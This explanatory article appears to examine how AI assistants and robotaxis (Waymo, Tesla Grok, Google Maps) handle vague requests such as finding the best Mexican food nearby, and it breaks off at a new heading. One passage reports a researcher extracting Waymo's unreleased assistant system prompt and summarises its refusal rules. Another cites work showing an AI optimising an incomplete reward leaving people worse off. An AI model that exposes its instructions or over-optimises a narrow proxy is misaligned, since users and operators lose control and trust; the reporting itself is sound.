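# AI assistants and self-driving cars that act on vague instructions

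## What a vague request leaves for the machine to decide

AI assistants are programs that take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out by searching, booking and using other software. Self-driving cars take narrower instructions. The passenger of a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, enters an address such as 2400 Mission Street and the car drives there. In both cases, the person has usually made the choices beforehand. A goal-level request instead states an aim and some limits but leaves the choice of means, or of the destination itself, to the machine. For example, if a passenger asks for the "best Mexican food within 3 miles", something has to turn that request into an address before the car can move.

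Even the address leaves a few details open. More than one city has a Mission Street, and the car still needs a route and a safe place to stop. These gaps rarely matter, because nearly every sensible way of filling them gets the passenger to the same place. The Mexican-food request is more seriously underspecified, because several different actions would satisfy it and the passenger would not value them equally. A dozen restaurants may fit the request, but the passenger would love only two of them and would have a bad evening at four others.

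### The parts of the request

"Within 3 miles" is a hard constraint, a limit that rules options out, but even this seemingly exact limit has at least two readings. Measured in a straight line, it covers a circle of about 28 square miles around the passenger. Measured along a regular grid of north–south and east–west streets, it covers a diamond of 18 square miles. A river with few bridges shrinks the area further. The starting point is also unclear, since it could be where the phone is now, the office the passenger will leave in an hour, or the hotel they have to get back to.

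The category "Mexican food" has unclear boundaries. Whether Tex-Mex counts depends on who is asking and perhaps on where they grew up. The request is also for food, not specifically a restaurant, so a food truck, a grocery store counter or a delivery would all fit the wording.

When a passenger asks for the best restaurant, "best" is the objective, the quantity the machine should make as large as it can, but it carries less information than any other word in the request. The best restaurant for one person eating alone may be a bad choice for a table of six with a toddler, and a twenty-dollar limit also changes the answer. So does the evidence the machine uses, since strangers' star ratings, a critic's list and the passenger's own past visits can each rank a different restaurant first.

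The passenger also leaves out details that a friend would mostly fill in without noticing. The restaurant should be open now and still serving when the car arrives. Somebody in the party may not eat meat. The request doesn't specify how many people are coming, how long they would wait for a table, or how they plan to get home, which matters if the best restaurant is at the edge of the robotaxi's service area.

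A machine can't carry out some vague instructions without more information. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta's research laboratory for describing what AI agents can do, uses "book a flight" as its example of an instruction with required information missing. The assistant must learn the origin, destination and time before it can buy a ticket. For the Mexican-food request, however, an assistant can fill every gap with a default and choose a restaurant within seconds without meeting an error, and the passenger may not find out which defaults it used until the food arrives.

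### The assistant and the driving system

Two separate programs would handle the request. The assistant interprets it, makes the choices it leaves open, and calls other services, while the driving system moves the car safely to a given destination. Waymo, the robotaxi company, keeps the two separate in its cars, where the Gemini assistant can request a pullover but does not otherwise control movement or routing, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026).

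Engineers separated choosing a destination from driving to it well before AI assistants could hold a conversation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a model that J. A. Michon published in 1985. Operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering and brakes. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres in traffic, such as when to overtake and how fast to go. Strategic effort is trip planning: whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. A British vocabulary entry, BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)*, gives the time scales as milliseconds for operational functions, seconds for tactical ones and longer for strategic ones. Both bodies define the "dynamic driving task", the job that a driving system takes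 over, as only the operational and tactical parts, which excludes choosing a destination.

The same boundary appears in North Carolina law. The state's statutes, which FindLaw (2023) reproduces, list choosing destinations among "strategic driving functions", and an occupant of a fully autonomous vehicle who performs only those functions does not count as its operator.

Better driving does not, by itself, produce a car that can choose where to go. The six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, rank how much of the dynamic driving task the system performs and under what conditions. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere that a typically skilled human could, but it would still be Level 5 if it accepted only street addresses. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the destination as a transient goal, which the car can set aside on arrival, and the safety constraints as invariant goals,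 which must hold for the whole trip. A driving system improves by meeting both kinds of goal more reliably, with fewer collisions, smoother stops and fewer trips cut short. Records of where pedestrians step off the kerb don't show whether a passenger liked a meal, so the car needs another source of information to choose a restaurant.

SAE International allows an exception for ride-hailing and delivery fleets, where an automated system may set the timing and routes and even choose the destinations. But the "user" whose purposes govern that choice is the dispatcher who runs the fleet. The standard has no category for the purposes of a passenger who makes a vague request about dinner.

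The word "autonomous" is ambiguous here. SAE International avoids it, partly because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Some transport researchers keep the word but apply it only to execution, meaning that the vehicle works out what to do and how to do it under its own internal rules. They propose the term "agentic vehicle" for one that can also interpret a goal, reason about why the trip is happening and consider what else might serve its purpose. Autonomy and agency can vary independently. A robotaxi that drives flawlessly but accepts only addresses is highly autonomous with little agency. A capable dashboard assistant gives a car some agency even if a human does the driving.

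If a passenger has a heart attack on the way to a restaurant, a vehicle that is merely autonomous safely completes the trip. An agentic one would detect that something was wrong, contact the emergency services and head for a hospital. This distinction is a conceptual proposal, not a description of an existing product. Almost everybody would want the change of course in this example, but a car with the same ability could also mistake a heavy sleeper for someone in medical trouble and drive them to the emergency room.

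### A ladder of requests

The table orders requests by how much they leave the machine to decide, from least to most. Each row adds a judgement to those in the rows above it.

| Kind of request | Example | Judgement that passes to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Address | "Take me to 2400 Mission Street" | Which route to take and where to stop |
| Named place | "Take me to Rosa's" | Which Rosa's the person means |
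| Category with limits | "Best Mexican food within 3 miles" | Which places qualify, and what makes one better than another |
| Open goal | "Take me somewhere nice" | What kind of place would count, and which limits apply |
| Unprompted action | No request at all | Whether the person wants anything, and whether to act on it now |

A self-driving car's task changes most when a passenger asks for a category of place rather than a named one. If the passenger asks for Rosa's and the car goes to the wrong branch, everyone involved will agree that it made a factual mistake. When asked for the best Mexican food, the car can get every fact right and still disappoint the passenger. A request for "somewhere nice" leaves even the type of place open, since a park bench with a view might suit the passenger better than any restaurant.

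When an assistant acts unprompted, it has no request to check its action against. For example, an assistant might see from the calendar that a meeting will run until eight, book a table nearby and have a car waiting. It has judged that the person will be hungry, will want company or solitude, and will not mind its acting without being asked. D'Oro and colleagues put something close to this at the top of their personalisation scale, where an agent predicts the user's next goal and recommends accordingly, but the user can still refuse a recommendation before anything happens. Their framework also makes execution depend on the permissions a user has granted. A person who has asked for nothing can only have granted a standing permission earlier, probably with other evenings in mind.

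The results of requests lower in the table are also harder to check. Anyone can see whether the car has reached 2400 Mission Street. A passenger taken to a taqueria can confirm that it serves Mexican food and is within three miles, but would have to eat at the others to know whether it was the best choice.

### Acting for someone else

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you would want when you cannot specify or observe everything. The person who delegates is the principal, and the one who acts is the agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as a homeowner and an estate agent or a customer and a grocer. Descriptions of the problem usually involve a conflict of interests, as when an estate agent prefers a quick sale to a high price.

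LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an agent with exactly the same incentives as the principal can still do something the principal does not want if the two know different things. For example, an assistant that earns no commission and has no other stake in where a passenger eats might send them to the highest-rated taqueria in range, which turns out to be standing room only. The passenger has a bad knee but did not think to mention it because it had never affected their choice of restaurant, and the assistant had no way of knowing about it.

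In the idealised economic model, if principal and agent share all their information, the principal can write a contract that makes even a self-interested agent behave. The problem is the gap in knowledge, and LaCroix lists three forms of it that apply fairly well to the restaurant example. In hidden action, the principal cannot watch the work, so the passenger does not see whether the assistant compared forty restaurants or took the top search result. Hidden information concerns the agent's abilities, which the passenger cannot fully assess before relying on them. Non-verifiability means that an outside party such as a court could not confirm what happened even if both sides saw it, and a judge would be unlikely to rule on whether one restaurant's carnitas were better than another's.

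Software differs from an estate agent in that, according to LaCroix, it starts with no values of its own, only the objective that people build into it. LaCroix argues that a mismatch therefore arises because nobody can write that objective completely and correctly. This claim fits the assistant better than the company behind it, which certainly has interests. LaCroix counts developers and companies among the possible principals, alongside the user.

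*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses the economics of contracts to explain why nobody can write the objective out in full. Contracts between people routinely leave cases uncovered, usually because covering them all would be impossible or too expensive. The paper treats the reward, the score that an AI system works to maximise, in the same way. Some gaps come from careless drafting, but the interesting ones would remain however careful the drafting was, so designers should aim for the best incomplete specification and expect some difference between what the machine pursues and what people want. In the restaurant example, a passenger who listed every preference about noise, salsa, parking and chairs would spend longer on the list than on choosing a restaurant unaided, when the vague request was meant to save effort.

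The harm done by the remaining gap depends on how hard the machine optimises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a machine whose reward covers only some of the attributes a person may care about. Under specified conditions, a machine that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually makes the person worse off without limit, whatever the starting point. In the taqueria example, the reward would cover rating and distance but leave out a chair. Choosing one dinner is a mild case because the assistant picks once from a finite list, and the worst result is a bad meal. The finding is more relevant to an assistant that keeps refining thousands of choices against the same few measures. The paper also finds that relaxing the model's assumptions can lead to much better outcomes.

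### From the words to the trip

The machine has six things to do between the request and the meal. It must interpret the words, which means deciding whether Tex-Mex counts and where the three miles begin. It must then find candidates, rank them by some notion of "best", and personalise the ranking with whatever it knows about this passenger. D'Oro and colleagues define personalisation as working out a user's intent without having to ask, which is a good reason to do it before asking any questions, since the assistant then needs to ask only about what it cannot work out. Next, it must decide whether to ask or act. Finally, it carries out its choice, books a table if one is needed, and passes an address to the driving system, which can treat it like any other.

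The order can change. A restaurant may report a ninety-minute wait after the car has set off, and the assistant then has to reconsider its candidates and perhaps ask the passenger a question. D'Oro and colleagues use a scale for handling unclear instructions, and they place agents that can do this in the middle of a task in its highest tier.

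## What cars and assistants do with a broad request today

Several companies now offer products that carry out part of a broad request, but each leaves different steps to the user. In a Waymo, the assistant can recommend a restaurant but can't send the car there. Tesla's assistant can set the destination, but a human driver stays behind the wheel. Google Maps finds restaurants and fills a shopping cart, then leaves the user to complete the order.

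### Waymo's assistant can recommend a place but not change the route

Waymo riders still request a car by entering a destination in the app, according to the company's app store page, *Get there with The World's Most Experienced Driver™*. Once inside the Ojai, a van Waymo designed for ride-hailing, riders can also talk to Google's Gemini, a feature Waymo announced in July 2026. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that the vans opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August.

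The rider presses an icon on the screen and can then ask Gemini for cooler air or the history of a monument, or ask, in Waymo's own example, "where is the best coffee shop nearby?" That question is close to a request for the best Mexican food within 3 miles. If a passenger on the way to a hotel made that request, Gemini could name a taqueria, but the passenger would have to change the destination themselves. If they asked Gemini to pull over instead, the car would probably stop some way short of the taqueria.

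An earlier document describes these limits in more detail. A researcher who had taken apart Waymo's app published the system prompt for a version of the assistant that Waymo had not yet released (wongmjane, *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*). A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user says anything, and this one ran to more than 1,200 lines. Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* covered the find in December 2025.

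The prompt gave the assistant twelve functions. They covered the cabin lights, music playback, the fan, the temperature, the car's current location and a call to rider support. None of them could change the route. Even a request to get out on the other side of the street counted as a change of destination, so the assistant had to send the rider to the app.

A second rule let the assistant give information but not act outside the car. It could tell a rider when a Trader Joe's closed, but it could not order food, reserve a table, send money or make a phone call. If a rider offered a credit card and asked it to order something, it had to refuse, and it was not supposed to then offer to look up highly rated pizza places. The rider had to ask for that separately. Under these rules, the assistant could have searched for Mexican food but could not have done anything else about dinner.

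The assistant had more freedom with the air conditioning. If a rider remarked that the car was stuffy, it was supposed to ask whether to change the temperature or the fan speed. If a remark strongly implied one action, it was supposed to take that action and then confirm it. The prompt's example of the second case is muddled, because the assistant responds to a chilly rider by asking what temperature they would like. Still, the general idea is sensible. A wrong guess about the fan causes a few seconds of discomfort, and the rider can reverse it at once.

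The released assistant differs from the prompt in at least one way: riders who want to stop early can now ask Gemini by voice, whereas under the prompt, Gemini would direct them to a button on the screen. The limit on routing remains. Waymo's news posts up to late September 2026 announce new cities, teen accounts and rewards for taking public transport, but no wider powers for Gemini.

Waymo may intend to loosen the limit eventually. The prompt's scripted answer was that the assistant could not change a drop-off "just yet", and it had other stock phrases about hoping to do more someday, though this wording could also be ordinary politeness. When TechCrunch asked about the find, a Waymo spokesperson said only that some of the features its team was trying "may or may not come to our rider experience".

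### Reasons for keeping the assistant apart

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the AI that drives its cars uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. These models help the car work out what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash scene. But they are too slow for real-time control and are poor at spatial reasoning on their own, so Waymo uses them to give hints to a faster system. A separate safety program checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

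Another concern is hallucination, in which a model presents false information as true. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He was criticising rival companies that use a single neural network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

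These are good reasons to keep a chatbot away from the steering, but they don't explain nearly as well why it can't change the destination. Choosing a restaurant doesn't require split-second control. If Gemini submitted an address, the driving system could treat it like one from the app and run the same checks on every path it then took. If Gemini made up a restaurant, it would waste the passenger's time but wouldn't make the car more likely to hit anyone. A more realistic problem is that Gemini might mistake a remark about tacos for an instruction and send the car across town, but a confirmation on the screen would catch most such errors. Keeping Gemini out of routing is simpler and leaves no doubt about who changed the destination.

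Waymo gives privacy as a reason for some of the other limits. The prompt instructed the assistant to cite security and privacy when it refused to place an order. The only personal information the assistant could use was the rider's first name, although the prompt's sample data included one rider's totals of 732 trips and 1,924 miles. In the released version, Gemini has no access to real-time driving data and stays inactive until the rider activates it.

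Waymo has much more information about its riders. Under its privacy policy, it uses trip data to identify places a rider visits often, suggest destinations and personalise what the rider sees, including any ads. A record of where someone has gone for dinner over the past year would help in choosing a restaurant, but the prompt barred the assistant from using such information.

Riders on other services also start by choosing a destination. When Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, riders chose from a short list of venues. Riders of Baidu's Apollo Go in China set their pick-up and drop-off points in an app. On Uber and Didi, the rider usually enters the destination before the app finds a car, with or without a human driver.

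### Tesla's assistant can set the destination

Well before Tesla had a conversational assistant, its navigation search bar had a button called Hungry, which lists popular restaurants nearby. Another button, Lucky, does the same for places such as museums and amusement parks. According to Tesla's *Maps and Navigation*, part of the Model X owner's manual, the driver chooses a place from the list and touches Navigate.

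Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, came to Tesla's cars in July 2025. At first it could only talk, and Tesla wrote in release notes quoted by Electrek that it "does not issue commands to your car". A software update in December 2025 let Grok set and edit destinations. In an example from Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice*, a driver asks to go to the grocery store, then for coffee, then home, and Grok builds the route in that order. It can also remove or rearrange stops during the trip. With Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers while a human watches the road, the car then follows the route.

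The driver doesn't have to name the places. In release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6.5* (2026), Tesla invites drivers to ask Grok for the best Thai restaurant nearby, a charging station within walking distance of a coffee shop, or a romantic sightseeing tour. A Waymo passenger who asked for the best Mexican restaurant nearby would have to finish the request by hand. Grok's pick becomes the Tesla's destination, so the driver relies on Grok to judge which restaurant is best as well as to search for one. The sightseeing tour is a vaguer request, since Grok has to decide what would make a series of stops romantic.

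If Grok picks a bad destination in a Tesla, the driver can correct it fairly easily. Once a destination is set, the touchscreen zooms out to show the whole route and lists the turns, so the driver can see where the car is heading and change the destination. The driver is also still responsible for supervising the car. Grok's navigation feature doesn't make purchases, so a driver taken to a poor restaurant loses only some time and electricity if they leave without ordering.

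Grok may have less information about a driver than a friend would. Tesla says conversations with Grok are anonymous to the company and not linked to the vehicle. This protects the driver's privacy, but it would also make it hard to combine what they tell Grok with the car's record of the restaurants they often visit.

Another Tesla feature, Automatic Navigation, acts without a request. When it is turned on, the car can set a route to work if the driver gets in at home on a weekday between 5 and 11 a.m. It can set a route home if the driver gets in at work between 3 and 11 p.m. It also suggests the location of any event in the driver's calendar within the next two hours that has a valid address. A destination the driver enters by hand overrides all of these.

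Automatic Navigation acts unprompted, yet it makes some of the easiest guesses in this field. Most people who leave home at eight on a Tuesday and have saved a work address are going to work. An assistant that starts a route to a restaurant because it is half past six would be wrong far more often. How much a person leaves unsaid is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to guess what they want, because a strong routine can supply the missing information.

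### Telling the car how to drive

Tesla also plans to let people direct the driving itself. According to TeslaMagz, an owner suggested on X in June 2026 that people should be able to tell Grok "turn right here" or "Drop us off right here, we'll walk", and that the car should then park itself. Musk replied that this would be possible in "about 3 months or so", which would be around September. Electrek compared the estimate with Musk's promises about unsupervised driving, whose target dates Tesla has repeatedly moved.

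In July another owner wrote that self-driving would be at least twice as useful in residential areas if the driver could tell the car which lane or driveway to enter. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied "Working on it", according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (IT之家, 2026). At the time of the report, Tesla had announced no release date, and a driver who wanted the car to take a different turn sometimes had to hint at it by switching on the indicator early.

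The update Tesla shipped that summer was more modest. Electrek reported from the release notes that it let Grok make phone calls, search for and play music, adjust the climate, open the glovebox and answer questions about the car. The update also let navigation learn a driver's routine.

Choosing a Thai restaurant is part of what SAE International calls strategic effort, and the assistant can finish it before the car moves. A command such as "turn right here" is tactical. The driving system has to judge within seconds whether the turn is legal and whether a cyclist is in the way, and it must be able to refuse. Misunderstandings are also more serious, because the driver has almost no time to notice a misheard "right" at a junction but several minutes to notice that Grok misheard a restaurant's name. Waymo's arguments about slow models and hallucination therefore apply much more strongly to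 commands like this than to choosing a restaurant.

### Google Maps fills the cart and the user pays

Phone assistants can go further than those in cars by preparing a purchase. Google Maps began with recommendations. Fortune (2025) reported in November that drivers would be able to ask the app aloud for places to eat, shop or sightsee. For cars with its software built in, Google gives the example of a driver who asks for cafes near the destination to visit while the car charges.

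Food ordering followed in August 2026 as part of Ask Maps, the app's conversational search. Google's announcement, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026), describes a user who asks the app to order spicy pad kee mao with seafood, to pick up on the way home. Ask Maps looks for open restaurants along the route that serve the dish, and it can take saved places and dietary needs into account. The user selects a restaurant, Ask Maps puts the dish in the cart, and the user reviews and completes the order. The feature is rolling out in the United States, starting with restaurants that use the payment companies Square and Toast, and Google says Uber Eats will follow.

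The user therefore steps in twice, to select the restaurant and to complete the order. Having the user complete the order protects their money, but having them select the restaurant leaves them with the decision they tried to delegate by asking for the "best" food. Someone who asks Ask Maps to order the best Mexican food within 3 miles still has to compare a handful of taquerias, although the app handles tedious tasks such as checking opening hours and finding the dish on the menu. In a Tesla, by contrast, Grok can make the choice, and the driver does everything that involves paying.

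Google has reasons to want both steps. Someone in a Tesla can correct a wrong destination on the way, but a restaurant that has started cooking may not refund the order. Ask Maps also has limited information. It can take a hotel booking or dinner reservation into account if the user connects it to Gmail, but Google leaves this connection off by default.

Most shopping and booking assistants have asked for a similar confirmation. Google's AI search began looking for restaurant tables in August 2025. It gathered open slots from several booking services and linked to the page where the user could finish the reservation. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT that September, and shoppers had to confirm the order, delivery details and payment before a purchase went through. In January 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping, food delivery and payment services, so a user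 could ask for a drink, approve the order and pay for it in the chat.

In November 2025, Amazon made an exception by letting its assistant buy a product without a tap from the shopper at the moment of purchase. The shopper named the product and a target price, and the assistant bought it if the price fell that far, after which the shopper had a period in which to cancel. These requests were hardly vague, because the shopper had already chosen the product and the most they would pay, leaving only the timing to the assistant.

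### Authorising a payment before the purchase exists

The Mexican-food request is harder to pay for in advance, because the person making it has not named a restaurant, a dish or a price. Ordinary online payment systems are built for a buyer who has seen and approved a particular total from a particular seller. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, an open set of technical rules, in September 2025, and designed it partly for purchases made when nobody is there to approve the total.

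The protocol relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records. If anyone changes a record after the user has signed it, the signature no longer matches, so the change is easy to detect. When the user is present, they sign a "cart mandate" for an exact list of goods at an exact price. When the user expects to be away, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand that sets out what the assistant may buy.

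Suppose someone going into a long meeting asks for the best Mexican food within 3 miles, for two people, at no more than $60, ready by eight. Under the protocol as Google first published it, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant writes down its understanding of the request in plain language and attaches the limits. These can include the price, the kinds of product, the permitted sellers, whether the purchase must be refundable, which payment methods the assistant may use and when the permission expires.
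2. The user reads this and signs it, typically with a fingerprint or face check that unlocks a key stored on their phone. They can then put the phone away.
3. The assistant shows the signed mandate to a restaurant. The restaurant's software checks that the signature is genuine, that the mandate has not expired and that the order it could offer falls within the limits. If it can't tell whether it is able to meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.
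4. The restaurant draws up the exact order and total, and signs them so that neither side can alter them later.
5. The assistant pays. A further record, the "payment mandate", lets the card network and the bank know that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

The signature proves that the user approved a set of words and limits, but not that the assistant chose well within them. A restaurant can check that a $54 order is under the $60 limit and that the food will be ready by eight. It can't confirm that it serves the best Mexican food within 3 miles, and it has little reason to mention a better place across the street. The protocol makes the hard constraints enforceable but leaves the assistant to judge which restaurant is best.

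The plain-language summary in the first step partly addresses this problem. If the assistant has measured the three miles from the office and the user is going back to a hotel, the user might notice before signing. But the user can only check the assumptions that the assistant wrote down. If the summary just repeats "best Mexican food", the user can't see how the assistant interpreted the phrase. A user who reads "the highest-rated restaurant that serves carnitas, including food trucks" might object to the food trucks.

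How much the limits protect the user also depends on how tightly the user sets them. A mandate that names no sellers lets the assistant buy from any suitable one, and a generous price limit does not rule out a poor meal. Someone who wants tighter control can list three taquerias and two dishes, but they will then have done most of the choosing themselves. The signed record would be useful evidence in a dispute over whether the assistant exceeded its instructions, though it does not by itself settle who should pay for a bad choice.

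The table compares the products with the protocol. The entries for Amazon's product and the intent mandate describe them as they were when the companies introduced them.

| Product or rule | What the machine may choose | What it may do | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Waymo's Ojai | Which places to recommend | Answer questions, adjust the cabin, pass on a request to pull over | Change the destination themselves |
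| Tesla's Hungry and Lucky | Which popular places to list | Show the list | Pick a place and touch Navigate |
| Tesla's Grok navigation | The destination and the stops | Set and edit the route, which supervised self-driving can follow | Supervise the car, and arrange and pay for any meal |
| Tesla's Automatic Navigation | A likely destination, from routine or calendar | Suggest a destination or start a route without a request | Turn the feature on beforehand, and override it when it is wrong |
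| Ask Maps food ordering | Which restaurants to offer | Put the dish in the cart | Select the restaurant, then review and complete the order |
| Amazon's purchase at a target price | When to buy | Buy once the price falls far enough | Name the product and the price beforehand |
| Intent mandate in Google's protocol | The seller and the goods, within the signed limits | Pay while the user is away | Sign the limits beforehand, and confirm if the seller requires it |

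## Finding candidates and deciding what "best" means

A signed mandate can enforce a price limit, but the assistant still has to find restaurants and decide which one is best. It starts by turning the request into search filters and an objective. "Mexican" becomes a category, and "within 3 miles" becomes a radius around the passenger's phone. The obvious stand-in for "best" is the star rating, because it is the closest thing to a measure of food quality in a places database.

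In an example from Google, a driver asks Gemini for highly rated sit-down restaurants along the way and mentions wanting to eat outside. Gemini searches Google Maps, offers three places with patio seating and asks whether the driver would like to hear about parking or vegetarian options. *Tesla's Grok is the best AI assistant I've ever used* (Wiltshire, 2026) describes a looser request, for a route to Newcastle that would end with the battery at 80% and pass somewhere decent for lunch near the charging stop. Grok set up the route in a few seconds, but a driver who sees only the route can't tell what Grok counted as "decent".

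The dialect or language of a request can also change the recommendations. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) compared restaurant requests in American English, Indian English and a mixture of languages. One model, mistral-small-3.1, recommended about three more Indian restaurants on average when the request was in Indian English. A request for Mexican food leaves less room for such guesses than a request for "somewhere nice".

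### Searching the database

A record in Google's places database can include a restaurant's rating, number of reviews, price level, opening hours, website and whether it is still in business. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) used these records to list every café, restaurant and bar in two areas of Bali, Canggu and Ubud, and ran into two problems that an assistant would also face.

The first was that a search returned at most 20 places. Whenever a search returned all 20, Pitenin split that part of the map into smaller cells and searched again, which took 760 requests in total. An assistant that sends one query for a three-mile circle in a large city may get 20 Mexican restaurants and no sign that there are 60 more.

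The second problem was that searching by category missed some places that serve food, such as hotel restaurants and coworking cafés. In the same way, a search for Mexican food could miss a good taco counter if the database lists it as a "grocery store".

### Checking that a place exists and is open

An assistant may also get names from web pages or from what its language model learned in training, and some of those restaurants don't exist. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. Across nearly a million queries, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named matched no real local venue. Newer models did better, but 24.3% of the restaurants GPT-6 Luna named still had no match, and web search lowered that rate significantly in only two of the five cities.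 When the models were given a list of 100 real venues and told to pick ten, almost none of their picks were invented.

Pitenin found that invented names were much rarer. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all using web search, answered 2,208 queries and named venues 12,439 times. Only one name, which came up ten times, looked invented. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies counted. Chen and colleagues treated every name they couldn't match as a failure, whereas Pitenin required much stronger evidence before calling a name invented and left about 12% of mentions unresolved. The locations probably matter too. Models invented more restaurants in American neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and Yelp reviews, and Pitenin studied Canggu and Ubud, which are busy tourist areas.

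An assistant can catch an invented restaurant fairly easily by looking it up and finding no record, but a closed restaurant may still have a record, a pin on the map and years of good reviews. The four systems in Bali recommended 14 permanently closed venues a total of 93 times. Checking each venue's business status in the database would catch some of these, but only if somebody had reported the closure.

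Looking up a name can also lead to the wrong place. Pitenin's matching software had to handle rebrands, nicknames and alternative spellings, and its remaining errors were mostly with similar names and short, ambiguous ones. If Rosa's has two branches, the assistant should keep the database's identifier for the branch it chose and pass it along with the address, because searching for "Rosa's" again when it is time to send the car could bring up the other branch.

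A restaurant has to be open when the passenger will arrive and order. Its listed hours may be for the bar and not the kitchen, so a taqueria that is open until midnight may have stopped cooking at ten. Hours may also be missing from the data. Pitenin's data had none for 70 venues, only because the request that fetched them had left out that field. An assistant that treated a blank as "closed" would have excluded all 70, although most of them were in the data because AI systems had recommended them. If the assistant can make phone calls, it could call the restaurant to confirm when it serves food.

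### Three restaurants and three winners

Suppose three taquerias pass every check. Restaurant A has 4.9 stars from 20 reviews and is 0.8 miles away by road. B has 4.6 stars from 900 reviews and is 2.7 miles away. C has 4.5 stars from 400 reviews and is 1.1 miles away.

If "best" means the highest rating, A is best. But 20 reviews are not much evidence. A new one-star review would lower A's average from 4.9 to 4.71, and B's by less than a hundredth of a star.

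A common remedy is to shrink each rating toward the average for similar restaurants, with a stronger pull on places that have few reviews. If that average is 4.2 and the designer gives it the weight of 100 reviews, the formula is:

score = (100 × 4.2 + n × r) / (100 + n)

Here n is the number of reviews and r is the restaurant's average rating. The formula has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary reviews, averaging 4.2 stars, to every restaurant. A has only 20 real reviews, so its score falls to 4.32. B has 900, so its score barely changes and it ranks first.

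Neither ranking accounts for the trip. If the assistant takes off a tenth of a star for each mile, C comes first.

| Restaurant | Raw stars | After shrinking | After shrinking and subtracting 0.1 star per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 reviews, 0.8 miles) | **4.9** | 4.32 | 4.24 |
| B (900 reviews, 2.7 miles) | 4.6 | **4.56** | 4.29 |
| C (400 reviews, 1.1 miles) | 4.5 | 4.44 | **4.33** |

Three defensible readings of "best" therefore lead to three different restaurants, and the passenger's request doesn't show which reading is meant. Somebody has to pick the numbers used in the ranking, and small changes to them can change the result. C beats B once the penalty for distance exceeds 0.075 stars per mile, and A returns to first place above about 0.41 because it is the closest.

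The weight of 100 is easier to justify, because a designer can estimate it from data. In the simplest statistical model, the right weight is the variance of individual reviews divided by the variance of restaurants' true averages. If reviews of the same restaurant typically differ from its average by one star, and restaurants' true averages typically differ from 4.2 by 0.1 stars, the weight is 1/0.01, or 100. In a city where true averages vary more, by 0.3 stars, the weight drops to about 11, so a near-perfect score from 20 people counts for more. A then scores 4.65 against B's 4.60 and is again ahead before the penalty for distance.

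### How much the stars reveal about the food

Shrinking also helps because the top-rated place on a long list tends to disappoint. Suppose 40 restaurants all deserve 4.2 stars, but chance pushes each rating up or down by a typical 0.2 stars. The highest rating will average about 4.63, so the passenger expects something special and gets a 4.2-star dinner. With only ten restaurants, the highest rating would average about 4.51, so a wider search makes the disappointment worse.

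Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It happens even if no one cheats, because picking the highest rating favours places whose ratings are too high by chance. Real restaurants do differ in quality, so the top-rated one is usually still a better choice than a random one, but by less than you would expect from its rating.

Other errors don't average out as reviews accumulate. People who review a taqueria have already chosen to eat there, so they probably like that kind of food more than the average passenger does. Customers with strong feelings also have more reason to write a review. The average of nine hundred reviews can therefore be a precise measure of the reviewers' opinions but a poor guide for someone unlike them.

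An assistant's choice of review site can also change which restaurant it ranks as best. Li and Hecht (2021), whose work Pitenin summarises, found that the same restaurants had different ratings on Yelp and Google Maps, and that the two sites' top-ten lists for a metropolitan area barely overlapped. If stars measured only the quality of the food, the lists should have been much more alike.

Rating inflation, where reviewers give high scores by default, pushes the scores of good and excellent restaurants closer together because scores can't go above five. Differences of a tenth of a star, which may be mostly chance, then decide the ranking. The order would stay the same if inflation raised every restaurant's score equally.

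Restaurants also have a financial reason to manipulate their ratings, and Pitenin cites two earlier studies that measured it. Luca (2016) estimated that one extra Yelp star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%, and found the effect only among independent restaurants. Anderson and Magruder (2012) compared restaurants just above and just below the points where Yelp rounds a rating up to the next half-star. Those that got the extra half-star were 19 percentage points more likely to sell out in the evening. The two groups should be about equally good, so the displayed stars themselves were bringing in diners. A full dining room is therefore weaker evidence of good food than it seems, because some of the diners came for the rating.

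Shrinking offers some protection against fake reviews. If a restaurant with 20 honest reviews averaging 4.2 buys 20 five-star fakes, its raw rating rises to 4.6, level with B, but its shrunken score rises only to 4.31. However, the formula counts fake reviews the same as real ones, so a restaurant that bought several hundred could still overtake its honest competitors. The assistant would have to look for other signs of fakes, such as a burst of reviews from new accounts.

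### Which restaurants language models pick

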